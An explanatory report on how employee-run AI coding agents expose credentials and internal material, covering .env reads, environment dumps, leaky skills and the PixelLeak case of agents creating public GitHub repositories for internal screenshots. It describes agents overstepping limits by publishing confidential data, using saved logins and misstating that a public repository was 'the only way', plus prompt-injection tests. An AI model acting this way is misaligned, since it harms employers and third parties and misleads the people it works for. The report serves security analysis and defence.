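# How employee-run AI agents put credentials in public or outside accounts, how the leaks are detected, and who is responsible

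## What it means for an agent to leak a credential

An AI agent leaks a credential when, during a task, it puts a password, key or token where people with no right to it can read it. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find out why the weekly sales report has stopped updating and to write up the fix for colleagues. The agent opens the project's environment file (usually named .env, a text file that holds a program's settings and often several credentials), finds the key to the sales database, tries a query with it and gets the report running again. It then writes up the fix, including the exact command that worked with the key still in it, and publishes the notes through the employee's personal account on a note-sharing site where new pages are public. Anyone who finds the page can now read the key, even though nobody has broken into the company's systems.

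### How an agent comes to have an employee's access

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run commands, edit files or call web services. Its language model can only produce text, so when that text is a request to open a file or run a command, a separate program does so and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model receives at each step. This repeats until the model produces no more requests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of a user who types only "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. If the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on its provider's computers, the program sends the context to those computers at every step, including the file contents and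 command outputs.

An employee-run agent is one that an employee starts and that works with the employee's own access, on a company or personal account. Usually nobody has to grant this access, because the agent's commands run under the employee's login on the laptop and the operating system applies the employee's permissions to them. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) conclude that a coding agent on a personal laptop can reach and use the secrets and logins there.

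Current models do use a login that happens to be open. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and ran five models through them. One was the case of an OpenAI agent that got into Australian government health portals. In 14 of 15 runs of that case, the models got into a non-public part of the portal by using a sign-in saved in the browser. They did so in none of the 30 control runs, which lacked the feature blamed in the original report.

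A human can block each step. Claude Code has a manual mode, in which the user approves file edits and shell commands before they run, and an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels by what the human still approves. The most important level here is the one where the human stops approving individual steps and reviews only the finished result, because by then a mistake may already have reached a shared system. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to eventually give in and choose "allow all". This is their judgement, not a measurement, but it is consistent with people using agents to save effort.

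### What a finder can do with each kind of credential

A credential, or secret, gives anyone who holds it access to a system. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' logins to particular hardware, describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent and every program it starts can read the credential, and anyone who obtains it can use it from anywhere. The harm from a leak depends on what the credential gives access to and how long it keeps working.

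Anyone who finds an employee's leaked password can sign in as that employee until someone changes the password, unless the service also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

A long-lived key is a string that a program presents instead of signing in. API keys and GitHub's personal access tokens are common examples. The key normally works without a second proof of identity until it expires or somebody cancels it, which may never happen. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, a stolen key to an AI service lets the thief use somebody else's paid quota, while a stolen repository or cloud credential may give access to source code, stored data and computing power.

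Short-lived tokens expire, often within hours, so a token on a public page may no longer work by the time anyone finds it. Jha and colleagues note that short-lived credentials limit the value of any single disclosure. That limit holds only if the finder cannot generate new ones. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes an intrusion in which thieves used malware to steal a developer's GitHub token. They used it to extract the credentials of an automated service account, then used that account to generate temporary tokens for Amazon's cloud. Those tokens carried far more permission than the job behind them needed, and the thieves became administrators within 72 hours. The temporary tokens expired, but this did not stop the thieves because they could request more.

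With a delegated login, usually based on the OAuth standard, the employee approves a connection once and the service issues the agent its own token with a stated set of permissions, so the agent never receives the employee's password. Anyone who finds a leaked token can do at most what the employee approved, and the employer can revoke it without affecting other access. The weaknesses are that the employee may approve broad permissions and that the service often also issues a renewal token, which can last for months.

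Delegated login is the safest of these for most purposes and, it seems, the rarest in agent tooling. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. About 88% of them needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Skills, which are saved instructions that an agent loads to repeat a kind of task, show a similar mix. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found that 29.7% of the credentials people had written directly into skills were API keys, 24.5% were tokens, 19.7% were passwords and similar secrets, and 8.8% were OAuth credentials.

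### From the file to the finder

A leak of the kind in the opening example has four stages:

1. The agent reads the credential, in a file, a command's output or a web page.
2. The credential enters the context and, with a hosted model, travels to the model's provider.
3. The agent writes the credential somewhere outside, on a public page or in an outside account.
4. Someone may find it there, and may use it.

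An outside account is a repository, storage bucket, website or service account that the employer does not control, including the employee's personal accounts. Security people call moving a credential into an outside account exfiltration. The exfiltration is unintended when it happens through an agent's action that neither the user nor an attacker meant as a leak.

One stage can happen without the others. An agent that uploads a whole project folder with one command may include the environment file without the file's text entering the context, so the model has no chance to detect a key. In other cases the credential enters the context but goes no further. Whether that counts as a leak depends on whether the employer has agreed that the model's provider may hold such material; Vyskočil and colleagues point out that the provider can read every prompt and file it receives. Writing the credential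 to an outside system is the hardest stage to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore the copy, but Anthropic warns that this does not undo actions on remote systems.

A credential is exposed once it reaches a place where unauthorized people could read it, whether or not anyone did. Confirming misuse requires separate evidence, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar address or a bill for computing that nobody at the company ordered. Reports often conflate the two. TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* relays a claim, from an unnamed source who spoke to Wired, that an Accenture contractor gave a Claude Code agent login details for a Pentagon network and that the agent sent them to an outside website. The source said that somebody could now be logging in unnoticed. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations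 to be without merit. If the incident happened, it was a serious exposure, but the account contains no evidence that anyone used the credentials.

Attackers can misuse an exposed credential quickly. The security company Sysdig reconstructed an attack of November 2025 that began with credentials in publicly readable storage on Amazon's cloud. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* reports that the intruder gained full administrator rights in under ten minutes from first access. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* adds that the credentials were valid access keys and that Amazon attributed the compromise to misconfigured storage. Neither account blames an agent for leaving the keys there, so the case is evidence only of what happens after an exposure. Misuse can also last for weeks. Biometric Update reports that an attacker found an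 exposed agent dashboard belonging to METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and got the agent to reveal the key to its model provider. The attacker then used the key for about three weeks, consuming model credits that METR valued at about $600,000.

### Who or what set the leak in motion

An agent can put a key on a public page for different reasons. It may have chosen that step itself: the user asked for a result, and the agent used a public site to produce it, as when coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public GitHub repositories under employees' accounts. Or the user may have told it to. People do give agents credentials and tell them where to find more; in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a security specialist at NordLayer says that engineers often direct assistants to fetch credentials. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page, email or file that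 the agent reads and then follows, which security researchers call prompt injection.

A single leak can result from both the user's instructions and the agent's choices. The employee in the opening example told the agent to write up the fix, but nobody told it to include the key or use a public site. If the employee had said "put it on my notes page", the employee would have chosen the destination, but the agent would still have chosen the contents. It helps to identify who decided each stage, even though a service's records may not distinguish an agent from the person whose account it uses.

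This distinction matters in practice because defences against prompt injection are designed to detect injected instructions, and an ordinary task contains none. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection that involved real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. Wang and colleagues say that in these cases the agent did its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard.

### How much the incident counts can show

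Cyera, which sells data-security products, has tried to count the damage that companies' AI systems do. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, research, the security press and practitioners' reports. They sorted the records with a series of prompts to an AI model and then reviewed the results by hand. They identified 344 cases that concerned companies, including 188 in which an AI system did the harm with no attacker involved. They found 27 reported cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise starting that December, which they link to the spread of coding agents that can work unattended.

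The 27 cases cover all kinds of damage. In the full set, the largest type is deletion of data and code, with 65 cases. Exposure of data and secrets accounts for 22, or 18 according to another line of the same report. The three main categories also add up to 218 instead of 188, and the report does not explain the difference. The exposures include customer records that a Sears chatbot left open to the public and the source code of Claude Code, which Anthropic exposed through a debug file. In neither case did an employee's agent publish a key. If exposures made up the same share of the 27 as of the full set, there would be two or three of them.

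The count depends a good deal on the definition used. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Eisner, 2026), another Cyera report published twelve days later, randomly sampled 500 cases, judged 219 relevant and classified 52 of these as data leakage, more than twice the 22 in the earlier report. Eisner describes them all as public incidents with a meaningful impact, but one of the examples is a laboratory test that harmed no real system.

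Some independent evidence supports the rise. Wang and colleagues, who work at a university, counted 13 agent incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59, so growing press interest does not easily explain the whole jump. But only ten of the 72 real-world harms they counted involved the disclosure of data, and they too could find only what somebody had made public.

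*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents mixes people's readiness to report, the amount of use, and the harm per use. Companies were putting many more agents to work over these months, so the count could climb even as each task became safer. An incident is also counted only if somebody detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and discloses it. Leaked keys tend to go undetected because a key on a public page breaks nothing, whereas people notice when a production database disappears. In a longer version of their report, Halamish and Tokarev concede that the exposure of a secret may never be made public, because the company did not notice it, or fixed it quickly and saw no reason to tell anyone. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered accounts of AI misbehaviour from posts on X, adds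 that developers inside companies often cannot share their transcripts for reasons of confidentiality.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit that its counts do not estimate how often such incidents happen. It catalogues 487 records, 92 of them failures with no adversary. Of those 92, 87 did real harm, though some involved self-driving machines rather than software agents. Kumar, HN and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, so it would presumably have welcomed a frequency estimate.

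Surveys can include incidents that were never made public, but they have other problems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), commissioned by the security vendor Token Security, found that two thirds of organisations had had an agent-related security incident in the past year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. A second Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the vendor Zenity, put the share at 47%. Both figures are far higher than the public record would suggest, and neither separates leaked keys from other incidents.

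## How credentials get into an agent's context

A credential enters an agent's context when a command or tool returns it as text. If a script uses a password to sign in to a database and prints only the records that come back, the agent that runs it doesn't receive the password. In ordinary work, credentials enter the context mainly because the agent asks for more text than it needs, and sometimes because a script prints one unnecessarily.

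### Reading a whole file to get one value

An environment file has one setting per line, with a name and a value. An agent that needs one value can search for that line, but opening the file is simpler and brings every value in it into the context.

According to TechRadar, the security company NordLayer described a case in November 2026 in which a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed changes to some software. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an environment file containing an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service. The assistant opened the whole file, which also held passwords for live systems, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time.

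The assistant then worked in a fresh copy of the project that had no environment file. Fresh copies often lack one because developers usually keep these files out of the shared repository. The assistant instead printed all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords and other credentials. Afterwards it wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output… I'd rotate them", meaning that the company should replace the credentials and disable the old ones.

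NordLayer is the only source for this account, and it benefits from a striking example because it sells AI Scout, the product that observed the sessions. TechRadar names neither the company involved nor the assistant, which makes the case hard to check, and it mentions no misuse of the credentials. But the agent would not have had to do anything unusual for this to happen, and the case shows how much a small change in one command can matter.

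The review needed one credential, the GitLab token, presumably to fetch the proposed changes. The file contained at least four others that had nothing to do with a code review. What reached the AI service depended on how the assistant got hold of the token:

| What the agent does | Credentials that enter the context |
|---|---|
| Opens the whole file | The GitLab token, the production passwords, the human resources token and the business intelligence credentials |
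| Prints only the line with the GitLab token | The GitLab token |
| Refers to the token by name and lets the shell fill in the value | None, unless the output repeats it |
| Prints all environment variables | Every credential set there, whether or not the task needs it |

If the token's name were GITLAB_TOKEN, the command `grep '^GITLAB_TOKEN=' .env` would print only its line. The company would then have had one token to replace, and the production passwords would have stayed on the laptop. Loading the value into a shell variable without printing it is even better, because the model then writes only the variable's name in its command, and the shell (the program that runs typed commands) fills in the value on the laptop.

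Using a credential's name in a command, instead of its value, also avoids saving a second copy. According to GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, when a developer approves a command and selects "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any token in it, in a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that thousands of such secrets are now public.

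Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer attributes the repetition to agents not retaining rules between sessions. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the project's instructions did persist and sent each new session back to the same file.

 

An instruction that gave the exact command for reading a single value might have prevented most of the exposure, but Jha and colleagues note that prompting alone does not reliably change what a model generates.

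A small test suggests that the NordLayer case is not isolated. The blogger Kevin Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six software projects and asked coding agents to look around the code and help set it up. Every agent leaked at least one secret from every project on every run. The agents leaked only one on average from the Canvas project, which Roleke suggests may be because its secrets are spread over several files instead of a single .env file. Helping with set-up gives an agent an obvious reason to open configuration files, so the test is weak evidence of how often agents would leak secrets during a code review. Jha and colleagues point out that no benchmark measures such leaks under realistic working conditions.

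### Printing the environment

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and passes on to any program it starts. Developers put credentials in environment variables because much software reads them from there and because this keeps them out of the code. The command `env` prints all the variables at once, including any credentials. An agent may have a good reason to run it, such as checking which settings exist after a program stops with an error about a missing one.

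An agent that reads the shell's environment variables can expose more than one that reads a single project's environment file, because the variables may include keys that the employee set up long ago for other work. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that agents can read every environment variable in the user's shell session except three. Those three appear from their names to hold tokens for GitLab's own services, so a key for Amazon's cloud would not be protected. The same document warns that an agent's shell commands can open any file, including those that match the project's .gitignore list, which developers use to keep files such as .env out of the repository.

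Even people who study agents' limits can expose credentials by mistake. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, each in a container whose network reached only the model's vendor and a mock service. But every agent's environment contained API keys for OpenAI, Google, Groq and DeepSeek, at most one of which belonged to the agent that was running. The container limited where an agent could send the keys, but the agent could still send them to the model's vendor.

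Blocking access to the environment file may not be enough either. Based on Claude Code's behaviour, the security company Knostic suspects that it loads .env files automatically through a common software package. If so, an agent that cannot open the file could still print the same values from its environment.

A user who approves each command can stop an agent from printing its environment variables, if they understand the command, but some set-ups give that approval in advance. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent set-ups in public GitHub repositories. In 67 (2.5%), the settings approved either all shell commands or broad use of a program that can run other code. Including set-ups with skills that pre-approve tools broadly, the total was 165 (6.2%). Employees may use looser or stricter settings on their own laptops than those in public repositories.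 The study did not measure whether any of the set-ups leaked anything.

### MCP configuration and instruction files

An MCP server connects an agent to a service, such as a database or a code host, and usually needs a credential for that service. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that most servers take the credential from a command-line argument or an environment variable, often filled in from a configuration file that the agent's application manages. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab worked this way.

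In normal use, the model never receives the key. It requests a tool, the server adds the key to its own request to the outside service, and only the result enters the context. The key enters the context if the agent opens the configuration file that contains it, as it might when a user asks it to add a server or find out why one won't connect. Since the file can list several servers, opening it can expose keys to several services. *Agent Authenticator* mentions that such files also turn up on public GitHub containing working keys.

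The previous section's figures on how MCP servers handle credentials come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management for agents and released a tool to address the problem along with the study. His team searched GitHub, downloaded the README file (the introductory documentation) from 5,205 repositories and had a language model classify each one, but did not analyse the code.

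The study covered roughly 3,600 servers, rather than the widely reported 5,205, because about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server. That roughly agrees with Skverer's statement that the sample covers about 19% of an estimated 20,000 servers on GitHub.

Skverer himself warns that the language model probably misjudged the best-known figure, the 88% of servers that need credentials. That figure combines the 53% of servers with static keys or tokens, the 8.5% with OAuth, and the 26.4% that mentioned credentials of a kind the model could not identify. Static keys account for about 86% of the servers whose credential type was identified, so they probably do far outnumber OAuth, though the exact percentages may be wrong. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% took them from environment variables, where a single command can print them.

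The sample favoured repositories with many GitHub stars and counted each server once, however many people ran it. The data are a year old and show what servers requested in 2025, but they don't show how many employees had a key in a readable file or how often an agent opened such a file.

Developers also paste keys into the instruction files that many agents load at the start of a session, so the keys enter the context without the agent looking for them. *The New .env*, from the security vendor Radware, examined repositories that had leaked a credential through such a file, and found that in two thirds of them the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Radware plausibly suggests that developers paste in the real key because a placeholder would not work, and then leave it there.

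Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI generated code* adds data notebooks, which save a program's output next to its code, and repository history, where deleted secrets remain in older versions. An agent searching that history to see when a bug first appeared could find a key that somebody removed from the current code years ago.

### Skills and scripts that print credentials

Developers often add print statements to a script to check that it works, then forget to remove them. This does little harm when one person runs the script on their own machine, but when an agent runs it, everything the script prints enters the agent's context. One published skill for Google Workspace printed both an OAuth access token and its refresh token, which removed much of the advantage of a delegated login.

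That example comes from *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, the largest study of this route so far. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, as of February 2026. They searched the skills' instructions and code for signs of unsafe credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate in Claude Code inside an isolated container, using fake credentials with a marker unique to that skill so they could trace any disclosure to its source.

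Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on a task where the material it read contained malicious instructions, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key. The researchers kept a skill for review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the attacked runs. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that met this test. They judged 437 careless, 83 malicious, and 907 harmless because those skills openly declared that they would send the credential and needed to do so. The 520 careless or malicious skills made up 3.1% of the sample and contained 1,708 separate problems.

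The careless skills had 1,371 of the problems, which fall into four groups. A skill can appear in more than one:

| Problem in careless skills | Number of problems | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Printing credentials in logs, debugging output or responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing credentials directly into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Passing credentials in command-line arguments or web addresses | 110 | 77 |
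| Leaving credentials in temporary files, command histories or caches | 5 | 5 |

Printing is by far the most common problem, making up 73.5% of the problems in careless skills, according to the study, and 59% of all 1,708 problems. Rarer problems can also be serious. One skill for packaging Mac software wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that other users of the computer could normally read. The malicious skills had another 337 problems in six groups, mostly hidden ways to run an attacker's commands and attempts to disguise them.

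The 3.1% figure is too high for leaks that happen without an attacker. The study classified 237 of the 437 careless skills as leaking under attack but not consistently in ordinary runs. The other 200, about 1.2% of the sample, leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs. The study also states that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution. This is hard to reconcile with its classification, in which only 283 skills, including the malicious ones, met the two-of-three threshold.

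In 72% of the cases where someone had written a credential directly into a skill, the project's change history mentioned an AI coding tool. The researchers suggest that such tools may be spreading insecure habits, but they give no comparable figure for skills without such credentials, and people who write skills for AI agents probably use AI tools more than most.

The method could also have missed leaks. The researchers traced credentials through code only in Python and JavaScript, and only within a single function. They did not follow credentials that the code first copied into another variable. Three runs may also not trigger every part of a skill. All the skills came from one marketplace, and a skill that nobody installs counts as much as a popular one. The study therefore shows reasonably well how published skills mishandle credentials, but it does not measure how often employees' credentials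 leak through them.

After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which they had written credentials into skills. Removing the text was not enough to make a credential safe, because the old credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository that do not pick up deletions from the original.

### The model's provider as the first outside recipient

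Once a credential is in the agent's context, the provider of a hosted model normally receives it at the agent's next step, before the agent writes anything to a website or an outside account. The agent sends its context to the provider at every step, so a file it opens early may be sent many times. The ten sessions in the NordLayer case probably involved many more than ten transmissions.

A company can avoid this by running the model on its own computers, though it may have to accept a less capable model. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Tool for Ensuring an AI Coding Agent Cannot…* (2026) recommends running the model locally for proprietary code, on a page that promotes NVIDIA's own software for the purpose. A company can also keep the credential out of the agent's reach, as *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) proposes.

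Sending a key to a provider is much less serious than publishing it where anyone can find it, including automated programs that search for keys. The provider is a single known company, normally bound by a contract and by its own rules on which staff may read customers' data. Even with the employer's agreement, a breach at the provider may expose the key, the provider's staff or contractors may see it during a review, or it may stay in stored records for as long as it works.

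Providers commonly offer different terms for business and personal accounts. Business terms usually exclude customers' data from training unless the customer agrees, while personal accounts often leave this to a setting that the employee controls. Retention periods also differ, and there may be exceptions for safety reviews or for conversations that a user submits as feedback. Because providers change these terms, an employer needs to check the version that applied to the account on the day of the exposure.

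A provider can delete a stored conversation, but it cannot easily remove one string from a model trained on that conversation. Models sometimes reproduce rare strings from their training data, though the chance that a given key would come out this way is probably small. Replacing the key removes the risk, even if the model can still reproduce the old one.

A personal account is worse for the employer even if the provider handles the data the same way. The agreement is between the employee and the provider, so the employer may have no right to see the stored sessions or have them deleted, and may not know they exist. TechRadar does not report which kind of account the engineer in the NordLayer case used, so it is hard to judge how serious the exposure was.

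Exposure to a provider is also easy to miss. Jha and colleagues note that secret scanning of repositories examines stored files, but an agent may reveal a secret in temporary output that nobody saves in a scannable form. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* raises the related problem of secrets in another company's retained data, which the employer usually cannot search.

Users may not know where their credentials went after an agent read them. In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Google's Antigravity coding agent had read and displayed secrets from a .env file without being asked. Nobody has independently confirmed the report. The user had already begun replacing the credentials and asked Google whether it retained or transmitted values that appeared in the terminal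 output.

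## How agents publish internal material to get past an obstacle

An agent can also publish internal material as a step in its task, when it needs to show people something and the private way of doing so doesn't work. The main evidence is *PixelLeak*, a study that the security company Glow published on 29 September 2026. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public pages of GitHub, the code-hosting service. Glow says that coding agents put them there while preparing ordinary software changes for colleagues to review.

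### Why the reviewers' screenshots ended up in public

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history, and each saved set of changes is a commit. Developers usually work on a branch, a parallel version of the project, rather than edit the main version directly. They then open a pull request, a page that proposes adding the branch's changes to the main version and lets colleagues comment on them. Anyone on the internet can see a repository and its pull requests unless the repository is private, in which case only people with access can see them.

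A reviewer can't learn much from the code alone about a change to how a screen looks. Developers customarily add screenshots from before and after the change, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*. A person can do this by dragging an image into the pull request in a web browser. A coding agent usually works through gh, GitHub's command-line tool, which could send only text until September 2026. Gupta's *gitshot*, the documentation for a tool that works around this problem, explains that GitHub's upload system accepted the cookies of a signed-in browser but not the tokens that programs use. Users had been asking GitHub to change this since 2020.

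The agent could still link to an image in the text of the pull request, and GitHub would display it there. But GitHub fetches linked images through an intermediate server that doesn't sign in, according to the agent that Glow tested, so images would load from a public repository but not from a private one. The agents created public repositories, uploaded the screenshots to them and linked to those copies from the private pull requests.

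Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), which relays a report from The Hacker News, adds an earlier step, in which the agent tries a private repository in the developer's own account. According to the article, the agent creates a public repository only after that upload fails or the reviewers can't see the result.

The agent could do this without any new permission. A company's GitHub repositories usually belong to an organisation, a shared account that the company administers. Employees join the organisation with individual accounts, which can also own repositories. The login that gh keeps on an employee's laptop can therefore often both write to the company's private repositories and create a public one under the employee's name.

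An agent with screenshots to deliver had roughly these options:

| Way of delivering the screenshots | Who can see them | Drawback for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer to attach them in the browser | People with access to the private repository | The agent can't finish the task alone |
| Save them in the private repository and link to them | People with access, if they open the file itself | The pictures appear broken in the pull request, according to Glow's test agent |
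| Save them in a new public repository and link to them | Anyone | None |
| Attach them with gh, from September 2026 | People with access to the private repository | Needs an up-to-date gh and a suitable login |

The public repository is the worst choice for the company, but in early 2026 it was the only one that let the agent put the pictures in place as requested and leave nothing for the developer to do. The two pictures looked as if a colleague had attached them to the private pull request, and the reviewer would have had to check their addresses to notice that they were hosted elsewhere.

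### What the images contained

The images were in more than 900 repositories. In 93% of cases, an employee had created the repository under their own username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub organisation would have missed the images. Glow doesn't define a "case", which could be a company, a repository or an image.

In one exposure, a developer at a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees asked an agent to check that a fix to a screen in the internal billing software had worked. After checking it, the agent created a public repository under the developer's own username and uploaded its screenshots, which included a utility company's billing records. The security team didn't notice because the agent had run on the developer's laptop and the images were outside the manufacturer's GitHub organisation. The screenshots were still online when Glow, which began notifying companies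 on 9 September, contacted the manufacturer.

This exposure harmed a third party that had no part in choosing the agent or its settings. If the billing screen had shown invented customers instead of real records during the check, the same mistake would have revealed only what the manufacturer's billing software looks like.

At a financial services firm, the images showed the internal console for treasury and settlement, including a screen for withdrawing dollars on behalf of a named institutional client. Two screen recordings showed the steps for moving money. A recording can reveal more than a screenshot because it shows every page the user visits, in order. A fraudster could use it to learn what a genuine request looks like, though Glow doesn't report that anyone did.

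The average is about 43 images per organisation and 14 per repository, but the distribution must be quite uneven, because one software vendor accounts for more than a thousand images. Many of the 300 organisations may have exposed only a few each. The total is also a poor measure of the damage, because a few images of a client's account could do more harm than hundreds of a settings menu.

### How the workaround spread

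Developers at about a third of the organisations used gitshot, a small open-source tool for publishing screenshots for code reviews. A tool of that name by Vipul Gupta matches Glow's description. Gupta describes it as "agent-first", and it works without a browser, so it is convenient for an agent that can only type commands.

Gitshot stores screenshots in GitHub releases, which developers normally use to publish finished versions of their software. Each release has a label called a tag and can have files attached for people to download. Gitshot uses releases because programs can upload files to them with an ordinary token. Glow found gitshot's images under the tag _gitshot, where anyone who knew the tag could download them. The images don't appear in the repository's normal list of files, so the repository can look empty to someone checking it.

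More than 100 public accounts exposed internal work through gitshot, including accounts at a major AI company and the financial services firm. At a payments company, four employees each had their own gitshot repository. Glow says that at "several large organizations" the agent found the tool and used it to get around the limits of gh. At the others, a developer may have installed gitshot and told the agent to use it, perhaps without realising that the pictures would be public. In that case the developer chose where the pictures went, even if the agent uploaded them.

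At the software vendor, the method spread through instructions the agents saved. Agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions to use on every development ticket (a written request for a piece of work). With this skill, they uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings of the company's product. They also published written summaries of features weeks or months from release, which a competitor could read without interpreting the pictures.

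An agent that meets the obstacle for the first time has to work out why the image won't load and what to do about it, and it might notice in the process that the repository is private for a reason. If its workaround is saved as a skill, other agents that load the skill repeat the same poor decision without working through the problem. They don't try the private route, so they never see a failure that could prompt them to ask the developer.

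Glow doesn't explain how the agents came to use the same method. The engineers may have kept skills in a shared project folder, so that one agent's file reached all the others, or the agents may have found the method separately, since they had the same tools and faced the same obstacle. The company could have stopped the practice by correcting a single file if the agents shared one, but it would have had to find each skill if there were a dozen separate ones.

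### The requirement missing from the agent's reasoning

Glow reproduced the behaviour in its lab. A tester asked Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 5, to change the header colour in a version of Minesweeper, and wanted to see that the result looked acceptable. The code was in a private repository called internal_sweeper. The agent created a public repository called pr-assets, put two screenshots in it and linked to them.

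The agent's written explanation amounts to the following argument:

1. The project's repository is private.
2. GitHub can't show images from a private repository in a pull request's description, because it fetches images without signing in.
3. The reviewers must be able to see the images.
4. The project's repository must contain nothing except index.html, the game's web page.
5. The images must therefore go in a different repository, and that repository must be public.

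The conclusion follows fairly well from the premises, but they omit the requirement that people without access to the project must not see the images. Step 5 violates that requirement. If the agent had included it, no arrangement of repositories would have met all the conditions, and the agent would have had to stop and tell the developer that it couldn't attach the pictures.

The agent had enough information to infer that requirement. It began its explanation by noting that the repository was private, but used this fact only to explain why the images wouldn't load. A human colleague would probably also take it as a sign that the owner didn't want strangers to see the project. Glow calls it common sense that internal screenshots shouldn't be public, which may be why nobody puts it in the request. Most of the harmful incidents Wang and colleagues collected followed the same pattern.

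The agent also wrongly claimed that a separate public repository was "the only way" to meet the two requirements. It could have asked the developer to drag the two files from the laptop into the browser, which would have taken less than a minute. An agent could also have used at least one private method on its own. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists gh-attach, a tool from spring 2026 which is described as offering uploads "privately scoped to repo visibility". Hardly anyone seems to have used it, so an agent could easily have missed it, but a quick search before creating a public repository might have found it.

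The test has several weaknesses as evidence about agents at work. Glow describes one session and doesn't report how many times it ran the test, the full wording of the request or which actions the agent needed permission for. The agent said in its explanation that the repository may contain only index.html, but Glow doesn't include that rule in its account of the request. If the testers added the rule, they ruled out one of the private options, which a developer's normal request might not do.

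A picture of Minesweeper isn't confidential in practice, so the test doesn't show whether an agent that publishes one would hesitate to publish a screen full of customer records. The manufacturer's billing screen suggests that at least one agent didn't hesitate.

Glow says that the explanation is representative of agents' reasoning at many of the organisations, but doesn't say what it bases this on. An agent's reasoning is normally in the session records on the employee's laptop or with the model's provider, and an outside researcher who finds a public repository wouldn't have those, though some agents may have left explanations next to the images. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to why it acted, so even the laboratory explanation shows only that the agent didn't mention confidentiality. Confidentiality may still have had some influence but been outweighed.

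### How far to trust the study

Glow sells endpoint security software, which monitors laptops and other devices. In its report, Glow emphasises that the agents ran on employees' laptops and that companies watching only their own GitHub organisations saw nothing. These points make a good argument for buying such software. The argument may well be correct, but Glow has a reason to present the problem as large and as invisible to other products.

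According to Mynavi News, Glow didn't publish how it found or counted the images. This leaves three questions that affect the totals.

Glow had to separate internal images from those published on purpose, because a public screenshot of a company's product might come from a leak or from an open-source project or tutorial. With 13,000 images, Glow probably automated at least part of this sorting, and it gives no error rate.

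Glow also had to match personal accounts to employers. Some people name their employer on their GitHub profile, and a screenshot may show a company's name. But a former employee's profile can be out of date, and a contractor may work for several companies. This uncertainty affects the figure of 300 organisations more than the number of images.

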